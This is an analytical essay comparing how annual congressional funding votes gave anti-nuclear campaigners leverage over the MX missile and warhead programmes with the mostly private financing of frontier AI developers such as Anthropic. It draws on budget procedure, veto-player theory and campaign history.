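# Congressional funding votes in anti-nuclear campaigns, and what leverage protest has over privately financed AI

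## How are nuclear weapons and frontier AI models paid for?

In the 1980s, American opponents of nuclear weapons directed much of their campaigning at Congress because it paid for the weapons. The largest campaign called for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A narrower campaign tried to stop the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads that the Air Force also called Peacekeeper. Congress had to vote on new money for such programmes every year, so protesters knew when the vote would come, how much money was involved and which senators and representatives they had to persuade.

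Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them) is funded differently. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the models with money from investors, lenders and customers, so the work doesn't depend on an annual vote. Campaigners against frontier AI therefore seem to lack the main source of leverage that protest has when the state pays, but how far that is true depends on how the money moves in each case.

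### From the president's request to a missile contract

Funding for a missile starts as a line in the budget request that the president sends to Congress, nominally on the first Monday in February. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees then write the annual authorization, a law that approves a programme and sets its terms or spending ceiling but normally provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the authorization describes it as a fairly reliable guide to how Congress will later vote on funding. Congress has passed a defense authorization for every fiscal year since 1962, so this step also preceded the funding votes of the 1980s.

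Congress pays for nuclear weapons through appropriations, which are laws that let a federal agency spend a stated sum on a stated purpose, usually for one year. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber has 12 subcommittees, and each drafts one bill. Nuclear weapons fall under more than one subcommittee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations. The defense subcommittees handle the Air Force and Navy, and therefore the missiles. The energy and water development subcommittees handle the warheads, because the Energy Department makes them. The House and Senate must then agree on identical text and send it to the president to sign or veto.

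If Congress hasn't finished a spending bill when the fiscal year starts on October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, such as the previous year's. If it passes nothing, agencies may have to stop work. Because a program funded yearly gets no new money unless Congress approves it, refusing funds can be easier than passing a ban.

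After Congress appropriates money for missiles, the military still has to sign contracts and pay for the work. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, traced one year of this money in *Status of Peacekeeper (MX) Fiscal Year 1984 Procurement Funding* (1984). Congress had appropriated $2.1 billion to buy MX missiles and had given the Air Force three years to obligate it (commit it by contract or order). By March 31, 1984, halfway through the fiscal year, the Air Force had obligated $486 million, or 23 percent, and its records showed no payments. Nearly all of the $486 million was in four contracts, one for each propulsion stage of the missile: $137.6 million for Thiokol, $125 million for Aerojet, $99.5 million for Hercules and $92 million for Rockwell's Rocketdyne division. The remaining obligations covered parts that take more than a year to make. The Air Force expected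 to sign contracts for the guidance systems in May and for the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads down to their targets, in August.

This timetable gave opponents more than one chance to block funding. The Air Force wanted 223 missiles, 100 to deploy and most of the others for test flights. It planned to buy them in six yearly batches, beginning with 21 in fiscal 1984 and ending with 18 in fiscal 1989, and each batch needed its own funding. Even after signing a contract, the government could cancel it under a standard clause allowing termination for its own convenience. It would then owe the contractor for finished work, costs already incurred plus a profit, and the cost of settling with subcontractors. GAO declined to estimate the total because it depended on the date of termination and the state of each contract. But incurred costs grow as work continues, so cancelling later would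 cost more.

### The two clauses behind the vote

Under Article I, Section 9 of the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A president therefore cannot lawfully use Treasury money to buy a weapon that Congress will not fund.

Another clause, in Section 8, lets Congress raise and support armies but forbids any appropriation for that purpose "for a longer Term than two Years". The Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* links its structure to the founding generation's widespread mistrust of standing armies. Long before the MX, executive branch lawyers had concluded that the limit does not apply to weapons, so it does not explain the repeated fights over that missile. In 1904 the Solicitor General, considering a contract to pay patent royalties on guns over more than two years, concluded that the limit covers supporting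 an army in the strict sense, but not arming and equipping it. The Attorney General relied on that opinion in 1948 to approve longer appropriations for aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* (2024), the Supreme Court has never ruled on this reading. A 2026 commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the two-year guarantee "now largely theoretical".

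The MX money, which was available for three years, fits that description. Congress voted on the missile every year because of the Treasury clause and its own practice of funding one batch at a time, which it can change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department requested $1.1 trillion for fiscal 2027 through the regular yearly bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure. Reconciliation money still requires an act of Congress, but it doesn't have to come up for a new vote each year.

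### The warhead plants

The state both paid for and owned the warhead complex. This arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that now oversees the weapons sites, recounts in *System of Management and Operating Contracts* that the Army Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract and keep the scientists and engineers it needed. This led to the government-owned, contractor-operated plant, which the state owns and a private firm runs under contract.

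The U.S. Congress turned the wartime arrangement into a legal monopoly with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), except research facilities too small to yield a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. All fissionable material in the country became the Commission's property, and Congress promised to compensate anyone who had owned some. Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. Ordinary violations carried up to five years in prison, and a violation meant to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. The Commission could hire firms to produce the material in Commission-owned plants if they submitted to frequent inspection and subcontracted nothing without permission. It could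 make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

In Section 19 of the Act, Congress authorized whatever sums were necessary and left the amounts to later appropriations. Money that the Commission obligated within the fiscal year remained available for payment for another four years. Congress could also let the Commission account for part of its money on its own certification alone, so legislators might control the funding without knowing exactly how it was spent.

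This model has lasted, though lawmakers have since added exceptions. Under the later text of *42 USC 2061*, the federal government is still the exclusive owner of production facilities, except for licensed ones and a few other kinds. NNSA lists eight laboratories, plants and sites, all run by contractors, including Honeywell in Kansas City. The current contract for Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, could run for 20 years if the government takes up every option. Even with a long contract, the operator still depends on Congress's yearly funding vote. If Congress refused the money, the contractor could not continue at its own expense, because it doesn't own the buildings or the plutonium.

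### Missile makers with one buyer

Thiokol, Aerojet, Hercules and Rockwell, by contrast, were private companies with shareholders, and the state monopoly on fissionable material did not cover rocket motors. They depended on Congress because they had no other customer. Their trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association, had complained about this a decade earlier in *Monopsony* (1973), titled after the economic term for a market with a single dominant buyer. The association's president wrote in the foreword that the government was "the sole buyer for so much of the specialized output" of such firms. The report listed the results: no commercial market for most of the industry's products, very long lead times, and abrupt shifts in what the government wanted and how much of it.

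The association was lobbying for more favorable procurement rules, so it had reason to stress its members' weakness. Still, the point is hard to dispute for a ten-warhead missile like the MX, which has no civilian use. Although private firms built the missile, Congress could stop it by refusing to fund it. It did not have to ban the firms from making MX stages, because nobody else would have paid for them.

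Private factories produced much of the nuclear arsenal, although people often contrast nuclear weapons with AI as a state-run technology versus a privately run one. Congressional funding votes gave campaigners leverage over these factories because the government was buying the weapons.

### Where the money for frontier AI comes from

Frontier AI models are paid for from several sources, most of them private. Investors buy shares in the companies that build the models, and customers pay for subscriptions and usage. Google and Meta, which build their own models, can also draw on profits from established businesses such as advertising. Lenders mostly finance the sites and chips on which the models run, through loans to cloud companies and data-centre developers and bonds that these companies sell. Federal contracts and tax breaks add some public money, but the state is not the main payer.

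Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest view of how frontier AI is paid for because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares. On November 19, 2026, it became the first major AI laboratory to list on the stock market, selling 980 million shares for about $81 billion (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The previous record for an initial public offering was the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

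In 1984 GAO estimated that the entire MX missile programme would cost $26.4 billion, including money already spent. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, so one share sale raised about as much, in real terms, as the government expected to spend on the MX over many years and many votes. A securities regulator reviews a company's disclosures before such a sale but does not decide whether its product should exist.

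Customers bring in a comparable amount over a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, 13 times the nine-month figure a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company nevertheless returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge on financing agreements.

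The same filing put Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, which would roughly cover the coming year's commitments but leave nothing for salaries or other expenses, and more than $800 billion would still be due later. The company is therefore counting on fast growth, further capital, or both. This makes it dependent, but in a very different way from Thiokol. When one chamber of Congress refused money for a missile, no other buyer stepped in, whereas if one investor declines to buy Anthropic's shares, another can buy them, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

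### What private control does to the nuclear comparison

The claim that protest loses its main source of leverage when the state is not paying assumes that anti-nuclear protest got its force from votes on funding. It also assumes that protesters have no similarly strong leverage over a company with its own capital. Either assumption could be wrong.

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. One limit of the analogy that researchers often raise is that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology early on, a point Hatz credits to 2024 works by Cha and by Vermeer. Other critics stress the role of non-state actors in AI research, or object that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the whole economy. This range of uses affects funding,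 because a general-purpose model can be sold to millions of customers, while missile makers had only one buyer because their product had one use.

Hatz still defends the analogy. She argues that much of its value does not depend on close similarity, because nuclear history supplies concepts, widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and helps identify what will not carry over to AI. In her view, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. That seems right, and the funding vote is a good candidate for such a lesson, though researchers have mostly overlooked it. Hatz sorts the 43 works under early development, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no heading for protest or legislative funding. Researchers name private control as a limit of the comparison, but her review does not show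 them working out how it affects campaigners' options.

The difference in funding between nuclear weapons and AI is partly a result of the 1946 Act, in which Congress made warhead production a state monopoly by outlawing private ownership of the plants and the material. The yearly vote on warhead money could constrain the weapons program partly because that ban was already in force. Opponents of frontier AI who wanted the same leverage would first need a comparable law, or a state project to replace the private ones. One proposal Hatz mentions is a government-led effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, which would have to be funded by appropriations.

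As a substitute, other researchers propose governing advanced chips somewhat as governments control fissile material, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who worked out this approach in 2024, concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. They also concede that controlling hardware may matter much less once a developer releases a model's trained weights, the files that make it work. Chips also belong to the companies that bought them, whereas the US government took ownership of plutonium in 1946.

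## Why can refusing money be easier than passing a ban?

The Air Force could not order its next batch of MX missiles until Congress had voted for the money. Because a yearly appropriation provides no new money unless Congress passes it, a weapon's supporters have to win every year. Opponents of a private activity have to win a law against it, since it otherwise continues. A company that owns its chips, for example, can keep training models on them until a law stops it.

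### What happens if nobody agrees

The idea of a default outcome draws heavily on research on local school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a vote in which one body, such as a school board, proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law usually fixes in advance, such as zero or last year's amount. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, called this level the reversion point. In Oregon, a district's reversion point depended on what it had spent in 1916, with 6 percent added for every year since.

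Their main result was that a worse fallback strengthens whoever writes the proposal. Suppose a representative wants 50 missiles and dislikes a surplus as much as a shortfall. She will accept a take-it-or-leave-it offer of up to 60 if rejecting it means keeping last year's 40, but up to 100 if rejecting it means getting none.

A default of zero therefore helps members who want no missiles, but it can push members who want a few to vote for many. Opponents usually need the votes of those moderate members. Moderates are better off if they can amend the bill, because they can then propose 50 missiles instead of choosing between 100 and none.

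### Counting the votes

The default matters more when it is hard to change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines "veto players" as the individuals or bodies that must agree to a change in policy. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) identifies those in the United States as the House, the Senate and the president, though a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override the president's veto. Any of the three can normally stop a law by refusing to agree, which makes each a "veto point".

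Tsebelis argues that existing policy generally becomes more stable as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart. Adding a veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the others. He doesn't regard stability as good or bad in itself, because people who like the current policy will want it to be hard to change.

A simple majority in Congress is often too small to change the law. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive vote is usually the one needed to override a veto or end a filibuster, the prolonged debate that a minority of senators can use to block a bill. Ending a filibuster usually takes 60 of the 100 senators. Because these thresholds apply whichever party is in power, Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, expects deadlock even when one party holds both Congress and the presidency. Overriding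 a veto is harder still. By McCarty and Poole's count, Congress overrode 104 of the 1,448 regular vetoes from 1789 through 1992, or 7 percent.

If every member votes, opponents of a weapon need 218 of the 435 representatives to strike its funding from the spending bill. The House must then hold its position in the conference committee, where negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single text, but the Senate and the president don't have to share its view of the weapon. Banning a private activity takes 218 representatives, usually 60 senators, and the president, or 279 people in all. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, or 357 people.

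| | Refusing a weapon's yearly money | Banning a private activity |
|---|---|---|
| House | 218 votes to strike the line, then a conference that holds | 218 votes to pass the ban |
| Senate | Cannot supply the money alone | Usually 60 votes to end debate |
| President | Cannot supply the money alone | Must sign, unless 290 representatives and 67 senators override |
| If no law passes | No new money | The activity continues |
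| The following year | Opponents must win again | The ban stays in force |

Defenders of a privately financed activity need far fewer votes than defenders of a weapon, because they only have to block a ban. Forty-one senators can do that by keeping debate open, and a president can do it with a veto that 34 senators or 146 representatives support. Defenders of a weapon have to get a funding bill passed, because a blocked bill provides no money.

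A ban's advantage is that it lasts. Opponents of a weapon must defeat its funding again the next year, whereas a ban stays in force until another law repeals it. The veto points that make a ban hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Bills now in Congress to ban some frontier AI work would have to get past those veto points.

### How a project can survive a refusal

The figure of 218 assumes that the House votes on the weapon separately and that its decision survives the rest of the process, and neither is certain. The money is part of a large bill that party leaders want to pass and that also pays for things the weapon's opponents support. Opponents usually need an amendment to remove the weapon's funding, and then they need the other chamber to accept the cut.

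The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, shows how hard that can be. It was a civilian project, and the sponsor of the 1992 amendment against it argued that the budget needed balancing, so the case is evidence about procedure more than protest. But Congress funded it through the yearly energy and water bill, which also pays for nuclear warheads.

In June 1992 the House voted 232–181 to strike $450 million for the collider, leaving $34 million to shut it down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). The Senate restored the money and prevailed in the final bill, according to FYI (1993), the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. In June 1993 the House voted against the collider again, 280–150. The Senate then voted 57–42 to keep the project and approved $640 million, FYI reported in *Back from the Precipice* (1993).

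The House then had to defend its decision against the conference committee. When the committee's text came back in October, a supporter of the collider tried to avoid a direct vote by returning it for unspecified further work. His attempt failed 159–264, according to AIP's FYI. Opponents then won a motion, 282–143, instructing the House negotiators to terminate the project. The committee gave in on October 21, although the collider's supporters were rumored to be still looking for a way to avoid termination shortly before it met (AIP's FYI, *It's Over*, 1993).

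By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug 11 miles of a planned 54-mile tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*. The final bill still included $640 million, but the money was to begin the shutdown. One chamber's refusal was enough to end the project, but only because the House was willing to reject the negotiated text of a bill that also funded many other things.

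Stopgap laws can also keep a project funded. Funding legally falls to zero when an appropriation lapses, but Kiewiet and McCubbins's *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* calls it misleading to treat zero as the real default, because Congress routinely passes a continuing resolution instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) found that Congress had used at least one in all but three of the 49 fiscal years since 1977. Recent ones have typically continued funding at a rate based on the previous year's, which keeps existing projects going during the dispute. They also usually bar agencies from starting new activities, so delay tends to help opponents of a weapon that has not yet received money and hurt opponents of one that has.

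In the 1980s the usual formula was less generous. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe a long-standing practice of letting agencies spend at the lower of last year's rate and the rate in a bill that the House or Senate had passed. A cut that only the House had passed could therefore take effect in the stopgap. A cut to zero was less certain to take effect. The first stopgap for fiscal 1999, which used a formula similar to those of the 1980s, had a separate rule that let activities with no money in the passed bills continue at the lower of the current rate and the rate the president had requested.

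Money left from earlier years also limits what a refusal can do. Halfway through fiscal 1984, the Air Force had yet to commit about $1.6 billion of that year's MX money. If Congress had refused to fund the next batch of missiles, the Air Force could still have signed contracts with that sum, unless Congress had also taken it back or restricted its use.

A presidential veto is less of an obstacle to refusing money than to passing a ban, because a president can reject a spending bill but cannot add money to it. Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this with requests and appropriations for 43 domestic agencies from fiscal 1948 to 1979. When presidents wanted to spend no more than Congress did, an extra percentage point of growth in the request was associated with about one extra point in the final appropriation. When presidents wanted to spend more than Congress did, the same increase was associated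 with less than half a point. Presidents vetoed 18 spending bills between 1948 and 1979, none for providing too little.

The study did not cover weapons. Its simplest model also predicts that presidents who want more money have no influence, but the data show that they have some, perhaps because they can appeal to the public or trade favors. Still, the results suggest that presidents can stop a ban more easily than they can reverse a refusal to fund a missile they want.

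### Riders and fenced funds

Opponents can restrict spending without removing a whole budget line by adding a spending rider, a clause in an appropriations law that forbids or conditions the use of funds for a named purpose. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) describes two common forms. One bars any of the funds from going to a stated purpose, as in a House amendment to a fiscal 1974 bill that targeted the space shuttle. The other sets a maximum amount.

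House and Senate rules generally keep new policy out of spending bills, so a rider can withhold money but cannot give an agency new instructions. During debate on the fortifications bill for fiscal 1910, the chair ruled out an amendment requiring all purchased material to be American-made, then allowed a version that barred spending "except for goods of American manufacture". The practical effect was much the same, but the second version only withheld money, and Congress has no duty to fund every activity it has authorized.

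House leaders can often keep a rider from reaching a vote. Members may offer a new one only after the House has finished reading the bill for amendment, and at that point the majority leader can move to end the amending stage. The House first adopted this restriction in January 1983, during the MX funding fights. Leaders can also bring up a bill under a special rule that lists the only amendments allowed.

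Fenced funds are money that Congress has approved but that an agency can spend only after a set condition is met, such as a further vote. Congress fenced money for the MX missile this way in 1984. If the later vote fails or never takes place, the money can't be spent, so supporters have to win twice. But if the law releases the money automatically unless Congress votes to block it, the burden shifts back to opponents.

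Fences, which make funding depend on a contingency, are harder to add on the House floor than simple riders. According to Saturno, such a clause generally counts as legislation, so a member can object to it unless the House has waived its rule against legislating in spending bills. Supporters of a fence may therefore need help from the leadership or have to put it in the authorization law.

### What a rider does to the president's choice

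A president can veto a separate ban without losing anything else, and the activity continues. If the ban is in a bill that funds the government, a veto also blocks money the president wants. Congress used this pressure in 1973 to end the American bombing of Cambodia.

On June 25, 1973, the House voted 235–172 to accept a Senate rider on a supplemental spending bill (Voteview, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 192*). The rider barred using money from the bill, or money Congress had already appropriated, to support combat in Cambodia or Laos. President Nixon vetoed the bill two days later. In *Veto of the Supplemental Appropriations Bill* (1973), he argued that the rider would wreck the chances of a negotiated peace in Cambodia. He also warned that nine agencies would run out of authority to pay salaries and expenses by June 28, and urged Congress to pass the rest of the bill immediately.

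The House failed to override Nixon's veto, which would have killed a separate ban. But Nixon still needed the money, and the fiscal year at that time ended on June 30. On the day of the veto, the Senate voted 67–29 to add the same prohibition to a bill extending the federal debt limit (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 233*). Two days later, it voted 64–26 to add a cutoff to the stopgap spending bill, starting on August 15 and also covering Vietnam (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 251*). The stopgap became law on July 1, and the bombing ended on August 15.

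A president can usually avoid a rider by vetoing the main bill and waiting for a temporary one without it. Congress prevented this by putting the cutoff in the stopgap. Romer and Rosenthal described this effect, in which the other side will accept more when its fallback is worse. Nixon still gained about six more weeks of bombing, so the rider forced only a compromise.

Timing also helped Congress, because American troops had already left Vietnam by the end of March. In 1970, while they were still fighting, the Senate had voted 55–39 against an amendment that would have used funding limits to force a withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations* concludes that funding cutoffs may have changed presidents' plans more than other measures did. After Congress repealed the war's authorizing resolution in January 1971, for example, military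 operations continued for another two years.

Later Congresses used similar clauses. In 1992 Congress attached limits on nuclear testing to the energy and water bill. In 1993 it barred spending on military operations in Somalia after March 31, 1994, unless the president requested more time and Congress authorized it. There were exceptions, such as protecting American civilians.

### A date, a record and another chance

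Funding votes also happen regularly, so campaigners can plan lobbying and demonstrations around them. A company's decision to start training a new AI model usually has no public date or recorded vote.

A recorded vote lets a movement hold individual politicians to account. In March 1971 the House voted 217–204 to stop funding the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing with government money (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*). Seven members switching sides would have reversed the result, so a campaign could see where a little more pressure mattered. Six days later the Senate voted 46–51 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, included that vote in its ratings of senators, and its *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) marks "No" as the correct vote.

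Campaigners who lose a funding vote can try again when the next funding bill comes up. The collider's opponents won by 51 votes in the House in 1992 but lost in the final bill, then returned a year later and won by 130. They also gained ten votes in the Senate. Supporters of a failed ban can also reintroduce it, but no deadline forces Congress to consider the subject again.

A project's supporters also get further chances to fund it. On May 12, 1971, less than two months after the House cut off funding for the supersonic transport, it voted 201–195 to resume it, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*. Time's *Half a Wing for the SST* reported that by then Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, broken up its design team and closed the Seattle factory where it was building the prototype. The revival soon failed, and Boeing never completed the plane.

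## How did the freeze and anti-MX campaigns use votes on money?

The organizers of the nuclear freeze campaign first wanted to show how many Americans agreed with them, and then asked Congress for a resolution that would not have withheld money from any weapon. They turned to funding after the House approved the freeze in May 1983 and, later that month, voted to go ahead with the MX missile. Other groups were already fighting the MX through its funding, and they had more success.

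### The freeze resolutions

Randy Kehler, who became the freeze campaign's first employee, began in 1980 by putting an advisory question about a freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts. It won by about two to one, even though Ronald Reagan, who promised a military buildup, narrowly carried the same area. In GBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, a 1987 interview, Kehler recalled that he and his colleagues had not wanted to take the idea to Washington until they had support across the country, because they expected to lose there without it.

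Congress took up the freeze sooner than the campaigners had planned. On March 10, 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield and two House members introduced identical resolutions. The resolutions called for the United States and the Soviet Union to decide when and how to achieve a mutual, verifiable freeze, according to the National Academies. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered an alternative that, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), called for a freeze at equal and sharply reduced levels of weapons instead of an immediate one. A politician could therefore endorse some kind of freeze and still support every new missile in the budget.

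The House rejected a freeze resolution 204–202 in August 1982. Kehler said the campaign had done almost no lobbying for it. That autumn, a freeze was on the ballot in ten states and 39 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the national electorate. Nine of the ten states approved it. Kehler and others asked to meet Reagan to discuss the result. The White House replied with a form letter that thanked them for supporting the president and said he was too busy.

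In May 1983 the House passed the resolution by about two to one. It was always unlikely to pass the Senate, where Republicans had a majority. Only 34 of the 100 senators supported it that March, according to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. It failed in the Senate, according to Washington County Heritage's *Nuclear Freeze*. Senate approval would have made little practical difference because the resolution was non-binding.

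Later in May, the same House voted to release money for the MX. Michael Mawby, then assistant director of the peace group SANE, explained the vote in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Michael Mawby, 1987* (1987). He said members who supported both the freeze and the missile had arranged to vote on the freeze first so that they could claim credit for arms control before backing a new weapon. Two of them, Les Aspin of Wisconsin and Norman Dicks of Washington, were leaders on both issues. Local activists were furious and began calling such members "freeze phonies".

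Kehler concluded that the campaign had misread its victory. He guessed that fewer than 100 of the roughly 250 representatives who voted for the freeze thought it was a good idea, and that the rest were under pressure from constituents and saw no downside to voting for it. This was a disappointed campaigner's guess, but the MX vote supports his main point. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar similarly argues that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections while diluting their support for it. He also found White House memos from 1982 in which aides discussed how to co-opt the movement. One aide, James Cicconi, thought the administration could do so only by adopting "freeze language".

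### Asking Congress to cut off the money

More than 500 delegates met for the freeze campaign's annual conference in December 1983. They decided to demand that Congress cut funding for nuclear testing and deployment, instead of continuing to ask for a resolution urging Reagan to negotiate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A-freeze campaign moves to push kindred candidates*. They also set up a political action committee to help elect candidates who favored a freeze.

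In The Peace Calendar's *Special plea from the U.S. Freeze Campaign* (1984), Glen Stassen, a member of the campaign's strategy committee, told Canadian supporters that the new strategy would get around Reagan because "Congress can halt funding for weapons systems whether or not the President agrees". The campaign wanted Congress to stop paying for underground nuclear tests, flight tests and deployment of ballistic missiles, and new space weapons. This would halt the MX, the submarine-launched Trident II and further deployments of the Pershing II, a medium-range missile the United States was placing in West Germany. The cutoff would last as long as the Soviet Union stopped equivalent testing and deployment. Stassen expected votes as early as May.

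Stassen was right that a president can't spend money that Congress refuses to appropriate. But the campaign's proposal covered many programs at once, and its allies put it forward as a separate bill, which Reagan could veto. To get around a veto, opponents had to strike each weapon from the yearly defense bills or attach the cutoff to a bill he needed to sign. Stassen was also counting on "our two-to-one support in Congress", but members had given that support to a resolution that required them to give up nothing.

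Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill for a mutual moratorium on testing and deployment on May 2, 1984. The index to that year's Congressional Record, GovInfo's *ARMS CONTROL*, lists a Senate counterpart. In June the public employees' union AFSCME endorsed the plan under the name Arms Race Moratorium Act. According to AFSCME's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze* (1984), Congress would suspend funding only while the Soviet Union made and kept the same commitment. The Soviet government could therefore have ended the cutoff, whereas a simple refusal to fund a missile depended only on Congress.

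The House voted on one piece of the plan on May 23, 1984, in an amendment to withhold Pershing II money until the following April. It lost 122–294, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 645* (1984), with fewer than half the votes the freeze had received a year earlier. The Pershing II was an unusually hard target because the United States had promised it to its NATO allies, but the count is closer to Kehler's estimate of real support than to Stassen's.

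Supporters also drafted a comprehensive freeze bill in 1984. Markey and Nicholas Mavroules, another Massachusetts Democrat, were among those who reintroduced it in July 1985, and it had a congressional hearing in 1986, according to a file published as the CIA's *VERIFICATION ISSUES ON STRATEGIC AND CONVENTIONAL WEAPON SYSTEMS* (1986). None of these bills became law.

Kehler came to think that turning toward Congress had itself hurt the campaign. He argued that a lobby has to work with whatever members will accept at the time, while a citizens' movement should hold out for the larger change. He thought the freeze campaign began to lose its way when it broke the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that Congress might pass. That description fits the moratorium plan, although the campaign adopted the plan only after the whole freeze had failed in the Senate.

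### Why lobbyists chose the MX

Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, joined the fight over the MX in 1982, after a long debate on its governing board about whether to work on nuclear arms at all. Fred Wertheimer, then its president, explained the decision in GBH's *MX Missile*, another 1987 interview. He considered the missile "a turkey" that the Soviet Union could destroy in its silos, which made it easy to argue against. Congress was also already debating it, and the dispute was over money, the only kind of fight he thought would have an effect.

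Wertheimer also wanted to set a precedent. As far as he knew, no administration had ever asked for a nuclear weapon and failed to get it. He thought that if Congress refused one, later presidents would have to justify their requests to legislators and the public, and he considered this more important than stopping the missile.

SANE had chosen the MX as a target several years earlier, when its staff were looking for a new issue after a campaign against the B-1 bomber. They thought the missile was dangerous and expensive. Mawby said it also appealed to them because the Air Force planned to move it around in people's "backyards", which gave residents with no interest in nuclear strategy a reason to oppose it.

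The two groups belonged to a coalition of dozens of organizations that met every week in Washington. Between meetings, the organizations asked their members around the country to contact their representatives. Wertheimer recalled seven or eight votes in two years, with the coalition returning after each defeat. It had allies on both committees that handled the missile: Mavroules on Armed Services, which wrote the authorization, and Les AuCoin of Oregon on the Appropriations subcommittee for defense. The coalition also recruited former officials whom members of Congress could cite without looking weak on defense, including former CIA directors William Colby and Stansfield Turner.

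Pressure from constituents mattered because many members had local reasons to support the MX missile, including contracts spread across their districts. Mawby described a representative who was so tired of the subject that he told his staff not to schedule any meetings about it during a recess. They booked him with a dozen farmers to discuss agriculture. The farmers gave him a letter opposing the MX, along with signatures from many others, and spent most of the meeting on nuclear strategy. Mawby didn't name the representative or report how he voted, so the story doesn't show whether this method worked.

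### A missile without a base

The Air Force had trouble finding anywhere to put the MX. It wanted the missile partly because it feared that Soviet warheads had become accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos, a danger MX supporters called the "window of vulnerability". Under President Carter's plan, 200 missiles would have moved among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada so the Soviet Union would not know which shelters to attack.

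Mawby spent three weeks in the two states in late 1979, putting scattered opponents in touch. Cattlemen, wheat growers and the Mormon Church came out against the plan. Two conservative senators, Jake Garn of Utah and Paul Laxalt of Nevada, privately told the Reagan White House that it could not put the missiles there.

Reagan dropped the shelters in 1981 and proposed hardening existing silos for the first missiles while the Pentagon looked for something better. UPI (1981) reported that in December the Senate voted 90–4 for an amendment by William Cohen and Sam Nunn that favored a "mobile and deceptive" system over fixed silos. Common Cause had not yet joined the campaign.

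In late 1982, the administration next proposed "dense pack", a plan to place the missiles so close together in Wyoming that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them. Many members thought this was absurd. The House debated it on December 7, the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and opponents compared the missiles to the American planes parked together at the Hawaii air base.

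That day the House voted by a wide margin to remove $988 million for building the MX but kept the research money. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called it the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon. Fifty Republicans voted with the majority. Dense pack was one reason, but the newspaper also cited the November elections, in which Democrats had gained 26 House seats, and the freeze movement. Representative Geraldine Ferraro of New York, who had twice voted to fund the missile, switched sides, saying she was "very much for the nuclear freeze".

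The MX missile survived. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) pointed out in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* that Congress had only held up the money for the first five missiles until the administration produced an adequate basing plan. In effect, Congress had fenced the funds, and Reagan could still get them with a plan it would accept.

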